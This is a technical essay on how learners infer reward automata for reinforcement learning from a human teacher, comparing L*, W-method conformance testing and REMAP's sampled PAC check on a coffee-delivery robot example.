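# Approximating equivalence queries with agent rollouts when humans teach reward automata

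## Why a person cannot confirm a reward automaton

A reward automaton, which most papers call a reward machine, is a small finite-state machine that scores a sequence of events. Its score for the latest event can depend on what happened earlier. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent tries actions in an environment and learns to choose those that bring the most reward. An ordinary reward function scores one step at a time, which does not suit many tasks. For example, a robot that enters an office should earn a reward if it is bringing the coffee somebody ordered, and nothing if it comes empty-handed, although the step through the door is the same. The automaton can distinguish the two cases because its state records whether the robot has picked up the coffee.

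Writing a reward automaton by hand is laborious and error-prone, as Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay note in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), and a mistake can lead to behaviour that nobody intended. In one family of methods, a program called the learner builds the automaton by questioning a teacher, ideally the person who wants the task done. Some of the questions are easy enough for a person, such as what reward a given sequence of events should earn. But the standard algorithm also has to ask whether its proposed automaton is right on every possible sequence, and it needs an example of an error if the answer is no. No person can answer that reliably, so researchers use weaker checks instead: lists of tests, random samples, or the behaviour of an agent trained on the proposed automaton. How useful such a check is depends on the role the original question plays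 in the algorithm.

### Labels, states and a delivery robot

A labelling function turns each step in the environment into a label, a short name for whatever happened that matters to the task. The automaton reads these labels one at a time and never receives the raw state of the environment. It starts in a fixed initial state, and each next state depends only on the current state and the label. A Moore machine attaches an output to each state, while a Mealy machine attaches one to each transition. Either form can express what the other does. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use the Mealy form for a treasure hunt in which finding the map, hiring a guide, reaching the treasure and visiting a jeweller, in that order, earns rewards of 10, 25, 90 and 35.

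The usual playground for these machines is a small office building. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a grid of rooms where a robot picks up coffee and mail, delivers them to an office and breaks any decoration it steps on. A coffee task in such an office is still the running example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). A variant of it has five labels:

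- c: the robot picks up coffee
- m: it picks up mail
- o: it reaches the office
- p: it breaks the plant
- n: nothing of interest happens

A sequence is worth 1 if coffee reaches the office and 2 if coffee and mail both do. If the robot breaks the plant first, the value stays 0. The first delivery that includes coffee ends the task and fixes the value. The target is the automaton that matches these wishes exactly. In Moore form it has seven states, and each state outputs the value of the whole sequence so far.

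| State | c | m | o | p | n | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Coffee | Mail | Start | Broken | Start | 0 |
| Coffee | Coffee | Both | Done-1 | Broken | Coffee | 0 |
| Mail | Both | Mail | Mail | Broken | Mail | 0 |
| Both | Both | Both | Done-2 | Broken | Both | 0 |
| Done-1 | Done-1 | Done-1 | Done-1 | Done-1 | Done-1 | 1 |
| Done-2 | Done-2 | Done-2 | Done-2 | Done-2 | Done-2 | 2 |
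| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 0 |

The automaton stays in the state Mail when the robot visits the office with only the mail, so the robot can drop off the mail, fetch coffee and come back (m o c o) and still earn a reward of 2.

A hypothesis is an automaton that a learner proposes. Two wrong hypotheses serve as examples here. Hypothesis A leaves out the plant. It has every state except Broken and treats p like n, so it values p c o at 1, while the target values it at 0. All of A's errors are over-valuations. Hypothesis B leaves out the mail. It has four states (Start, Coffee, Done-1 and Broken) and values c m o at 1, while the target values it at 2. All of B's errors are under-valuations.

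Both errors are hard to find by chance. Of the 125 sequences of three labels, A is wrong on exactly two, p c o and c p o, and B is wrong on c m o and m c o. Both hypotheses are right on all shorter sequences.

### What an agent does with the automaton

An agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the policy could look only at the robot's position, it could not tell a trip to the office with coffee from a trip without it. So the agent also keeps track of the automaton's state, and trains on the product of environment and automaton. A situation in the product is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u the state of the automaton. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton moves along with it:

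P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition table. In the delivery example, the reward for a step is the rise in value, which is the output of u′ minus the output of u. The rewards over a whole sequence add up to the sequence's value.

With this construction, a reward that depended on history depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states and the step taken from it. *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in plain language, calls such a reward Markovian over the pairs, although it is not Markovian over environment states alone. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so standard training methods apply unchanged.

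A rollout is the trajectory an agent produces by running a policy in the environment, and the labelling function turns it into a sequence of labels. Training needs a complete automaton but not a correct one, so an agent can train on A or B just as well as on the target. It then has no reason to walk round the plant if trained on A, or to fetch the mail if trained on B.

### How L* learns an automaton

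The standard algorithm is L*, which Angluin published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It originally learned machines that accept or reject a sequence, but the same steps work for a Moore machine with several output values. L* uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the teacher receives one sequence and returns its value, which in the accept-or-reject setting is whether the sequence is a member of the target set. In an equivalence query, the teacher receives a hypothesis and either confirms that it is right on every sequence or returns a counterexample, a sequence for which the hypothesis and the target give different values.

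1. The learner keeps an observation table. Its rows stand for prefixes (ways a sequence can begin) and its columns for suffixes (ways it can go on). Each cell holds the value of prefix plus suffix, which the learner gets from a membership query. The table also has a row for every stored prefix extended by one label.
2. Prefixes with identical rows count, for now, as the same state. The table is closed if every extended prefix has the same row as some stored prefix. If one does not, the learner has found a new state and stores that prefix.
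3. The table is consistent if stored prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows after any one further label. If two of them come apart, the learner adds a suffix that separates them.
4. Once the table is closed and consistent, the learner reads off a hypothesis, with one state for each distinct row.
5. It asks an equivalence query. "Yes" ends the run. If a counterexample comes back, the learner stores it with all its prefixes and returns to step 2.

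On the delivery task, the learner starts with only the empty prefix stored and every cell is 0, so its first hypothesis is a single state that values everything at 0. Suppose the teacher answers with the counterexample c o, which is worth 1. The learner then finds that the empty prefix and c have the same value but lead to different values after o, so it adds the suffix o. Adding this suffix reveals the prefix c m, which is worth 2 after o, and the table is soon closed and consistent again, with five states.

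This second hypothesis has Start, Coffee, Both and the two Done states. Breaking the plant sends the robot back to Start, as if it had only dropped what it was carrying, and mail picked up before the coffee does not count. So the hypothesis overvalues p c o and undervalues m c o. It still agrees with all 52 cells of the table, and the algorithm has no further membership queries to make.

Suppose the teacher now returns p c o, worth 0. To separate p from the empty prefix the learner adds the suffix c o, and the new column splits off Mail as well. The table now has seven distinct rows:

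| Prefix | no suffix | o | c o | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Start |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | Coffee |
| m | 0 | 0 | 2 | Mail |
| c m | 0 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| c o | 1 | 1 | 1 | Done-1 |
| c m o | 2 | 2 | 2 | Done-2 |
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken |

Without the last column Start, Mail and Broken are indistinguishable. The third equivalence query gets a "yes".

Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which can never have more states than the smallest correct automaton. L* therefore needs at most as many equivalence queries as the target has states, a bound set out in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. The bound here is seven, and L* needed three. It needs far more membership queries (the final table has 138 cells, though some share a sequence), but their number also grows only polynomially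 with the size of the target and the length of the longest counterexample.

Numbers may not be the easiest thing to ask a person for. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replace the membership query with a preference query: which of these two sequences is better, or are they equal? Their algorithm, REMAP, fills the table with unknowns and collects constraints on them, for instance that c m o is worth more than c o. Comparisons fix an order but no amounts, so REMAP's analysis assumes strong feedback, meaning that every counterexample arrives together with its correct value. The equivalence query itself stays. A teacher who can only compare would have to give a pair of sequences as the counterexample, such as c o and c m o against hypothesis B, which values them equally. (A hypothesis that ranks every pair correctly is what Hsiung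 and colleagues call order-respecting equivalent to the target, even if its numbers are off.)

The run shows why the equivalence query is hard to do without. It exposes states that the learner's own questions have missed, and only it can end the learning. For any finite set of answers a learner has collected, some other automaton agrees with all of them and differs on a longer sequence. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, recalls that membership queries alone do not allow learning in polynomial time, even if the learner knows a bound on the target's size, and proves that equivalence queries alone do not either. L* needs both kinds of query. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, points out that half of the correctness proof is immediate, because learning stops only when the teacher accepts a hypothesis. The proof therefore depends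 on the teacher's "yes" being right. If a teacher accepts a wrong hypothesis, the algorithm returns it, and no later step can catch the error.

### Why a person cannot answer the equivalence query

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) remarks that when a domain expert answers the queries, "it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries", while asking the expert to classify single cases seems reasonable. Rens and Raskin, who applied L* to reward machines, likewise write that in practice one typically cannot ask a teacher whether the hypothesis is correct.

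Nobody can check every sequence the question covers, because there are infinitely many. But this does not fully explain why a person cannot confirm a reward automaton, since a program that has both automata in written form can answer the question in finite time. The program runs them side by side and searches the pairs of states they can reach together. The target and hypothesis A have at most 7 × 6 = 42 such pairs. The pair is (Broken, Start) after p, (Broken, Coffee) after p c, and (Broken, Done-1) after p c o. The values in the last pair are 0 and 1, so p c o is a counterexample. If the search ends without finding a pair whose values differ, the two automata agree on every sequence.

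Infinity is a problem only for a teacher without a written target automaton, such as a person teaching a robot. Hsiung and colleagues note more generally that exact equivalence queries may be infeasible if learner and teacher lack a common representation. In experiments, a researcher picks the target automaton and has a program play the teacher. Outside experiments, anyone who had a written target could give it to the robot and skip the learning.

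The closest evidence suggests that people would also struggle to check a hypothesis by reading it and comparing it with what they want. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for an agent in a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for constraints over time, and participants had to judge whether they would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. Average accuracy was 45%. According to MIT News, it made no difference whether people saw the formula, a version in words or a decision tree. People with training in formal specifications did only slightly better than novices but were much more confident. Participants also tended to trust the rules in front of them and overlook ways to lose, so their errors leaned towards acceptance. A teacher with that habit would probably accept something like hypothesis A.

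Working through examples did not help much either. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, ran a similar experiment with 55 people, some of whom had to produce trajectories before they answered. They needed three trajectories that obeyed the specification and won the game to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. Accuracy was 66% for this group, 67% for a group whose trajectories a program also checked, and 62% for people who just answered, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between the groups were not significant. Three winning trajectories don't prove that a specification is valid, because it may also permit a loss.

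How far this carries over to reward automata is uncertain. Both experiments used logical formulas (43 to 97 symbols long in the later one), and a drawing of seven states with arrows may be easier to follow. On the other hand, the experimenters had told the participants exactly what counted as winning, an advantage that a teacher often lacks.

A person who wants a robot to bring coffee to the office may never have thought about the plant it could knock over. If they see a sequence in which this happens, they know at once that the sequence deserves no reward. But until they consider that case, they have no rule about plants to check a hypothesis against. Even someone who reads automata fluently would have this difficulty, and I think it is the deepest of the three.

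### Why a bare "no" is not enough

A person might still manage a weaker answer, saying "no" because the robot's behavior seems wrong, without being able to name a sequence. But if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only "yes" or "no", no learner can succeed with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the target. Angluin sketched the argument in 1988, and Wissmann has since proved it in Agda, a system in which a computer checks every step.

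Suppose there are two labels and the target rewards exactly one sequence of length n and nothing else. The target needs only n + 2 states, but there are 2ⁿ candidates for the rewarded sequence. A membership query about a wrong candidate returns no reward and rules out only that candidate. An equivalence query about an automaton that rewards just one wrong candidate gets a "no" and also rules out only that candidate. Proposing an automaton that rewards several candidates doesn't help, because the answer is "no" whichever of them the target rewards. In the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For n = 20, the target has 22 states and the learner may need 1,048,575 queries.

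Counterexamples remove the difficulty at a stroke. The learner proposes an automaton that rewards nothing, and the only possible counterexample is the password itself.

This is a worst-case result, and the delivery task is much easier than guessing a password. Its rewards lie two or three labels from the start, so a learner that tried all short sequences would soon find them. The bound matters for tasks where the reward depends on one long, specific sequence of events. In those tasks, a teacher who only senses that the hypothesis is wrong gives the learner almost no information, and someone or something else has to find the sequence that shows the error.

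## Conformance testing: a fixed list of test sequences

Conformance testing replaces the equivalence query with a finite list of sequences, which the teacher can value as in membership queries. Any sequence on which the teacher and the hypothesis disagree is a counterexample, and if there are none, the learner accepts the hypothesis. Rens and Raskin point to this as the practical substitute when the target is a reward machine. Agreement on the list can imply agreement on every sequence, but only if the maximum number of states in the target is known.

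The classic technique is the W-method, which Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Chow applied to software in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978).

### How the W-method builds its list

Each test joins three pieces:

1. An opening from the transition cover. The tester picks one sequence that reaches each state of the hypothesis, then adds every one-label extension of these sequences. Together they use every transition.
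2. A middle part, which can be any sequence of at most k labels, or nothing. The tester chooses k.
3. A suffix from the characterisation set, a set of sequences chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis give different values after at least one of them.

Hypothesis B, which ignores the mail, has four states, and the suffixes "nothing", o and c o are enough to tell them apart:

| State of B | Reached by | no suffix | o | c o |
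|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee | c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Done-1 | c o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transition cover consists of the empty sequence and 4 × 5 extensions, which already include c, c o and p, so it has 21 sequences. With k = 0 there is no middle part, so the list has 21 × 3 = 63 tests, or 55 without duplicates. One of them joins the opening c m to the suffix o. B values c m o at 1 and the teacher values it at 2, so this test exposes the missing mail, as do m c o and c m c o.

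Hypothesis A, which ignores the plant, does no better. It has six states, the same three suffixes work for it, and its list for k = 0 has 31 × 3 = 93 tests, including p c o. The W-method is not biased toward either over-valuing or under-valuing errors, because it derives the tests from the hypothesis's transitions, regardless of which sequences earn a high reward.

### What a passed list guarantees

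If the hypothesis passes and the target has at most k more states than the hypothesis, the two agree on every sequence. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) restates this result and extends it to non-deterministic and weighted automata. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) splits the proof into two steps, which are easy to follow on B.

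Suppose a target passes all of B's tests. The empty sequence, c, c o and p must then lead to four different states in the target, because the target reacts to the suffixes differently after each one. If the target has at most three more states, three further labels are enough to reach them all, because each time we follow every possible label from the states already reached, we find at least one new state until none are left.

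The second step checks the transitions. The transition cover adds one more label to test every transition out of every target state, and the suffixes show where each transition leads. Each target state responds to the suffixes like exactly one state of B, and every label takes matching states to matching states. The two automata therefore stay matched along sequences of any length, and matched states have the same value.

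Without the bound, no finite list of tests is enough, because the target could differ from the hypothesis on a sequence longer than any in the list. The longest test for B with k = 3 has eight labels. If a teacher objects only when the robot takes ten coffees before delivering, tests that short can't distinguish the teacher's target from one without this rule.

The observation table in L* already contains exactly the tests that the W-method would build from the same prefixes and suffixes with k = 0, so the W-method adds no tests for an L* learner unless it allows at least one middle label (k ≥ 1). This also means that L* could never propose B, although a person or a program drafting an automaton from a task description might. The five-state hypothesis in the earlier L* run agreed with all 52 cells of its table (26 × 2) and was still wrong. With k = 1 the list grows to 312 tests, including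 p c o and m c o.

### Finding an error and ruling one out

Certifying B against targets of up to seven states requires k = 7 − 4 = 3. There are then 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 middle parts, which gives 21 × 156 × 3 = 9,828 tests, or 6,906 after removing duplicates.

Five labels is also a small alphabet. In many environments, several propositions can be true at once, so each label is a combination of true and false propositions. Five propositions give 2⁵ = 32 labels, and the transition cover then has 1 + 4 × 32 = 129 sequences.

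| k | Target may have up to | Tests with 5 labels | Tests with 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 states | 63 | 387 |
| 1 | 5 states | 378 | 12,771 |
| 2 | 6 states | 1,953 | 409,059 |
| 3 | 7 states | 9,828 | 13,090,275 |

These counts include duplicates. Each extra state multiplies the work by roughly the number of labels. Yet the first row contains the test that refutes B, even though the target has seven states and the guarantee for k = 0 covers only four. Finding an error takes far less work than certifying that there is none. A tester who can run only a limited number of tests can reasonably use the list for k = 0 or 1 to search for mistakes, without claiming anything if none are found.

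The bound is a guess. Chow wrote that "human judgment must be used in estimating the maximum number of states", since anyone who had the correct design would not need the test. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, doubt that a small bound is realistic, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. If the teacher in the delivery example also cared whether the robot had left the lights on, the target could grow from seven states to fourteen. Certifying B would then take k = 10, which means about 770 million tests even with only five labels.

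Their own result eases this considerably by replacing the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance. Every state of the target must lie within k labels of a state that the tester's chosen sequences reach. The W-method's list is complete for all such targets, however many states they have. In the delivery example, B lacks three states: Mail is one label from the start, Both is one label after c, and Done-2 is two labels after c. So k = 2 is enough, and 1,953 tests suffice instead of 9,828. By their formula, the same list also covers some targets with as many as 106 states. For a model of a FreeBSD network server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 covers some machines with as many as 9,309 states.

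This also better describes which wrong hypotheses pass. If one does, the target must have some state more than k labels away from every state the tester's chosen sequences reach. Counting rules and long passwords create such states, but a forgotten plant usually doesn't.

### Shorter lists

Most of the effort in automata learning goes into testing hypotheses, so researchers have tried to shorten the test lists. The Wp-method, which *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes, chooses suffixes state by state. After the four sequences that reach B's states, it tries all three suffixes. After any other opening, it tries only those that separate the expected state from the rest. If B should be in the state Broken, for example, the suffix c o is enough. For k = 0, this shortens B's list from 63 tests to 35, which still include c m o.

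The Wp-method and the related HSI method keep the wider guarantee based on distance. Vaandrager and Melse found counterexamples for three other methods, H, SPY and SPYH, which keep the guarantee for a bounded number of states but can miss errors in larger targets that the W-method would catch. Vaandrager and Melse also give a test for whether two states are apart, meaning that some recorded continuation has produced different outputs from them. A program can use this test to check whether the answers collected so far satisfy a sufficient condition for completeness, which could spare a teacher some questions.

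Bigger savings require assumptions about the target. Kruger and colleagues (2024) drop labels from the middle part if they have no effect in the hypothesis. In a toy coffee machine, this cuts the number of tests from 112 to 12. They also tested models of components in ASML's chip-making machines, which had 25 to 289 states. Their method mixes several restricted lists with the full one and favours whichever has been finding counterexamples. It learned 12 of 23 models in at least 80% of runs, while the baseline learned 3 within the same budget. The gain was slight on small and medium-sized models.

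This shortcut makes me nervous for reward automata. B's mistake is that mail has no effect in it, and the method would rely on that mistake by allowing only c in most of the middle part. This would reduce the 9,828 tests to about 1,100. The last two labels remain free, so c m o stays in the list. But suppose the teacher counts the mail only once the robot has collected three letters. The full list contains m m m c o, and the reduced one does not. The mixture therefore needs the full list.

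A tester can stop at the first error, and running the tests in random order usually finds one sooner than a fixed order does. The randomised versions also draw middle parts of any length, so they can find a distant error that a list with small k excludes. But they reach the guarantee only in the limit, unless the tester records which tests have been run.

Knowledge about errors can also shorten tests. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) study systems in which an error, once it occurs, persists whatever happens next. Tests can then stop at the first error, and the list stays complete for systems of this kind. The savings are much larger if the learner also knows in advance exactly which sequences lead to errors. With that knowledge, learning a 115-state ASML model took 8,368 input symbols on average, including testing, while the standard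 algorithm had found only 27 states after a million symbols.

The delivery task has two similar dead ends, the broken plant and the coffee delivery. Ten of B's 21 openings continue past one of them, and a teacher who stated both rules could skip those ten. But a teacher who can state the rule about the plant has already supplied what hypothesis A is missing.

*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) handles large alphabets by testing one representative of each relevant kind of input. In one example, the numbers −11, −2, 7 and 14 stand in for all the integers. If a designer knew that the target sorts the 32 labels into five kinds, the 13 million tests would fall back to 9,828. The method needs a complete list of the conditions that can matter, plus the usual bound on the number of states. Someone who has never thought about the plant will leave it off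 that list, and labels that differ only in whether the plant broke will then share a representative.

### When a person gives the answers

Chow's original procedure already had a person in the teacher's role. It tested a design against a specification that might exist only in prose, so someone had to read the specification and judge every response. Chow worked through three systems with pencil and paper, assuming each time that the correct version had no more states than the design (k = 0). A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which uncovered eight errors. A process-control module with 5 states needed 48 tests and had one subtle error. A reduced telephone-switching design with 11 states needed 135 tests, but the checking was never finished, for what Chow calls nontechnical reasons.

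At thirty seconds per answer, B's 55 distinct tests for k = 0 take just under half an hour. The 6,906 for k = 3 take about 58 hours, and 13 million would take more than twelve years of continuous work. Chow noticed that many tests share a beginning, and a person who gives the running value as a sequence unfolds also answers the tests for all its beginnings. This leaves 34 sequences for k = 0, but still 4,250 for k = 3.

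The guarantee also assumes that every answer is right. There is little direct evidence on how accurate people stay over hundreds of such questions, but they presumably do worse when tired. Even a steady 1% error rate would give a 42% chance of at least one mistake in 55 answers, and about 69 mistakes in 6,906. Some mistakes would hide a real error in the hypothesis, while others would look like counterexamples and cause L* to add states to explain them. Rough scores cause a separate problem. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that the standard lists can be incomplete when answers need not match exactly, unless the suffixes separate the states by a wide enough margin. B's values of 0 and 1 are far enough apart if scores are off by less than half a point.

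Chow remarks that checking the responses can help a person find gaps in the specification. The test p c o, for instance, draws the teacher's attention to the plant, which they had not thought about. This works only for events that have a label. If the labelling function reports a broken plant as n, no test can cover it, however long the list is.

A person may also want to see the behaviour before judging it, but the robot cannot produce many of the label sequences. If the coffee machine is several steps from the office, the robot produces something like c n n n o, never c o. A tester can leave out the n's by assuming that uneventful steps change nothing, and Rens and Raskin let their learner use this assumption when the agent can recognise such steps. The assumption would hide an error if the teacher cared whether the coffee got cold on the way. Demonstrations on a real robot also need a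 reset before every test, which includes replacing the plant if it broke.

Other sequences are impossible even with pauses. In an office with a single plant, the robot cannot break it twice, so p p never occurs, and neither does anything that begins with it. More generally, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) prove in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* that if an environment cannot produce a sequence, it cannot produce any extension of it. A tester can therefore skip an impossible sequence and all its extensions without affecting the agent, which will never meet them. But this requires knowing which sequences are impossible, and not having seen a sequence is poor evidence that it cannot occur. In their 2026 experiments on network protocols, Kruger and colleagues also inferred the sequences to rule out from 10,000 random runs. When the learner relied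 on those inferences, 87% of its attempts ended with a wrong model. None did when it used rules that the researchers had worked out from the written specification.

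## REMAP: checking a hypothesis on random sequences

A tester who doesn't know the maximum number of states in the target can draw sequences at random and check whether the hypothesis values them correctly. If it gets enough of them right, it is probably right on most other sequences from the same source. This guarantee is weaker than the one a complete test list gives. One version of REMAP, the algorithm that learns from comparisons, checks hypotheses this way. Hsiung and colleagues presented it in 2025 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, alongside a version whose equivalence check is exact.

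### From comparisons to a hypothesis

REMAP relates the unknowns in its table by sorting the table's sequences with quicksort, using a preference query to the teacher for each comparison. When the teacher calls two sequences equal, REMAP merges their unknowns. After the sort, the table has no more distinct unknowns than there are possible values, so the learner can compare rows and complete the table as L* does.

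The result is an automaton with states and transitions, but its outputs are still symbols. The constraint solver Z3 then replaces the symbols with numbers from the list of possible values, chosen to satisfy every comparison so far.

In the delivery example, the possible values are 0, 1 and 2. The table at first holds only the empty sequence and the five single labels, and the teacher ranks all six as equal. REMAP therefore proposes an automaton with one state, and the solver picks that state's value arbitrarily. If it picks 2, almost any sequence is a counterexample, and the first equivalence query is used to correct that value. Once the table contains c o and c m o, the teacher's rankings divide the sequences into three ordered groups. The values 0, 1 and 2 fit these groups in only one way, so the rankings determine all three values.

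### The teacher has to give a value

Hsiung and colleagues distinguish several kinds of feedback. Strong feedback gives a counterexample with its correct value, while weak feedback shows only that the learner's value for the sequence is wrong. In between, the teacher could name a few values that include the correct one. If the solver assigned 2 to the single state, weak feedback on the sequence n would leave 0 and 1 as possible values, while strong feedback would give the value as 0.

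Strong feedback limits the number of equivalence queries. Every counterexample either reveals the value of a group of sequences or forces the learner to add at least one state. The learner starts with one state and no known values, so if the target has n states, at most n − 1 counterexamples can add states and at most one per possible output can reveal a value. Hsiung and colleagues therefore put the limit at n + |outputs| − 1 equivalence queries, which is 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 for the delivery task. L* needs at most seven because it never has to guess a value. REMAP can finish early if the solver happens to guess well.

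A person who can say only which of two deliveries is better cannot give strong feedback. REMAP's membership queries don't require numerical rewards, but its equivalence query still does.

### The exact check

The exact version compares the two automata directly, using a variant of an algorithm by Hopcroft and Karp that merges states into groups. It starts by assuming that the two initial states are equivalent and merges them. If two states are equivalent, the states that follow them under the same label must be equivalent too, so the algorithm merges those as well. The target and hypothesis A have 13 states between them, so there can be at most 12 merges. A plain search through the pairs of states that the two automata can reach together may have to visit 42 pairs.

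For A, the merging soon puts the target's Broken, worth 0, in the same group as A's Done-1, worth 1. These values conflict, so the assumption was false. The labels that led to the conflict form p c o, the same counterexample that the plain search finds.

This check is fast and always correct, but like the plain search, it needs a target written in the same form as the hypothesis or in a form that a program can translate.

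### The sampled check

The sampled version needs only a teacher who can give the value of one sequence at a time. It draws random sequences and compares the teacher's value for each with the hypothesis's value. It stops at the first disagreement and returns that sequence with the teacher's value. If a set number of sequences produce no disagreement, it accepts the hypothesis. Angluin proposed this in 1988 as a practical substitute for asking a domain expert an equivalence query, and credited Knobe and Knobe with using random tests to learn grammars in 1976.

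Hsiung and colleagues first draw the length of each sequence from a geometric distribution. The sequence stops after each label with probability 0.2, so the average length is five. They then pick each label uniformly from the alphabet.

The guarantee is called PAC identification, for "probably approximately correct". A learner PAC-identifies the target if it always stops and, with probability at least 1 − d, ends with an automaton that errs on at most a fraction ε of the sequences drawn from a given distribution. This must hold for any distribution over sequences and any ε and d between 0 and 1.

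The number of samples follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose a hypothesis errs on more than a fraction ε of sequences. A single random sequence fails to expose it with probability below 1 − ε.
2. If the tester draws m sequences independently, all of them fail to expose it with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The learner may ask several equivalence queries, and each one gives a bad hypothesis another chance to slip through. Angluin therefore allows a failure probability of d/2 in the first round, d/4 in the second and d/2^k in the k-th. However many rounds there are, these shares add up to no more than d.
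4. Setting e^(−εm) ≤ d/2^k and taking logarithms gives the sample size for the k-th query:

m_k ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

For ε = d = 0.05, round 1 needs 74 samples and each later round needs about 14 more than the one before. Round 9, the last possible one in the delivery example, needs 185. The nine rounds need 1,167 samples in total, compared with the 6,906 distinct tests that certify hypothesis B against targets of up to seven states.

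The 95% applies to the whole procedure. If someone ran the learner many times, at most 5% of the runs would end with an automaton whose error rate is above 5%. Once a particular hypothesis has passed, the probability that its error rate is at most 5% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the learner was to propose a bad hypothesis.

Angluin's shares shrink faster than they need to. *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* (Yarullin and Obiedkov, 2020) replaces d/2^k with d/(k(k + 1)). These shares also add up to d, but the sample size grows with the logarithm of k instead of with k. The reduction is small over nine rounds, from 1,167 samples to 1,100, but the total would fall from about 76,000 to about 21,000 over a hundred rounds. When Yarullin and Obiedkov used both schemes to learn logical rules from 80 artificial data sets, the new one cut the average number of queries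 from about 91,000 to 44,000.

A tester who knew there would be at most nine rounds could give each round a share of d/9, which takes 104 samples per round and 936 in all. But the limit of nine depends on the number of states in the target, and random sampling was supposed to avoid having to guess that number.

### What a 5% error rate can hide

Hypothesis B ignores the mail, so it is wrong on exactly the sequences that bring both coffee and mail to the office. To find its error rate under REMAP's sampling, let x(u) be the probability that a random sequence will complete this delivery, given that the target is in state u and another label follows.

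Each of the five labels has probability 0.2. A label that completes the double delivery contributes 0.2 to x(u). A label that breaks the plant or delivers the coffee alone contributes nothing. Any other label leads to a state v, which may be u itself, and contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × x(v) = 0.16 x(v), because the sequence continues with probability 0.8. From the state Both, for example, o completes the delivery, p breaks the plant, and the other three labels leave the state unchanged, so x(Both) = 0.2 + 3 × 0.16 x(Both).

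| State u | Equation for x(u) | 5 labels | 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 + 0.48 x(Both) | 0.3846 | 0.1250 |
| Coffee | 0.32 x(Coffee) + 0.16 x(Both) | 0.0905 | 0.0114 |
| Mail | 0.48 x(Mail) + 0.16 x(Both) | 0.1183 | 0.0125 |
| Start | 0.32 x(Start) + 0.16 x(Coffee) + 0.16 x(Mail) | 0.0491 | 0.0022 |

The equations are for five labels, and B's error rate is the value for Start, 4.9%. A second calculation by the same method confirms this. A random sequence delivers coffee, with or without mail, with probability 0.1183, and coffee without mail with probability 0.0692. The difference is 0.0491.

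B therefore satisfies ε = 0.05. But the best policy for an agent trained on B takes the coffee straight to the office and earns 1 instead of the available 2. An error on one sequence in twenty halves the reward because B is wrong about the sequences a good agent should produce. ε measures errors on random sequences, most of which never complete the task.

With five labels, the test would probably catch B anyway, though the guarantee doesn't cover this. The 74 samples in the first round would miss it only 2.4% of the time, and 60 samples are enough for a 95% chance of at least one counterexample.

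The odds change with a larger alphabet. Suppose there are 32 labels: c, m, o, p and 28 others that have no effect on the task. The same recursion, with probability 1/32 for each label, gives the last column of the table. B now errs on about 0.22% of sequences, and a 95% chance of one counterexample takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00217), or about 1,380 samples. Other wrong hypotheses also become hard to catch:

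| Hypothesis | Error rate, 5 labels | Error rate, 32 labels | Chance of passing 74 samples, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence is worth 0 | 11.8% | 1.25% | 39% |
| A, which ignores the plant | 12.9% | 0.29% | 80% |
| Five-state hypothesis from the L* run | 10.1% | 0.26% | 83% |
| B, which ignores the mail | 4.9% | 0.22% | 85% |

The first row is the most worrying. REMAP would never propose B, because its table, like that of L*, would already contain c m o. But if the solver picks 0 for the single state at the start, REMAP's first hypothesis assigns 0 to every sequence. With 32 labels, the learner would then stop at this hypothesis in about two runs out of five. An agent trained on this automaton gets no reward and so has nothing to learn from. The PAC guarantee still holds, because the error rate of 1.25% is well below 5%.

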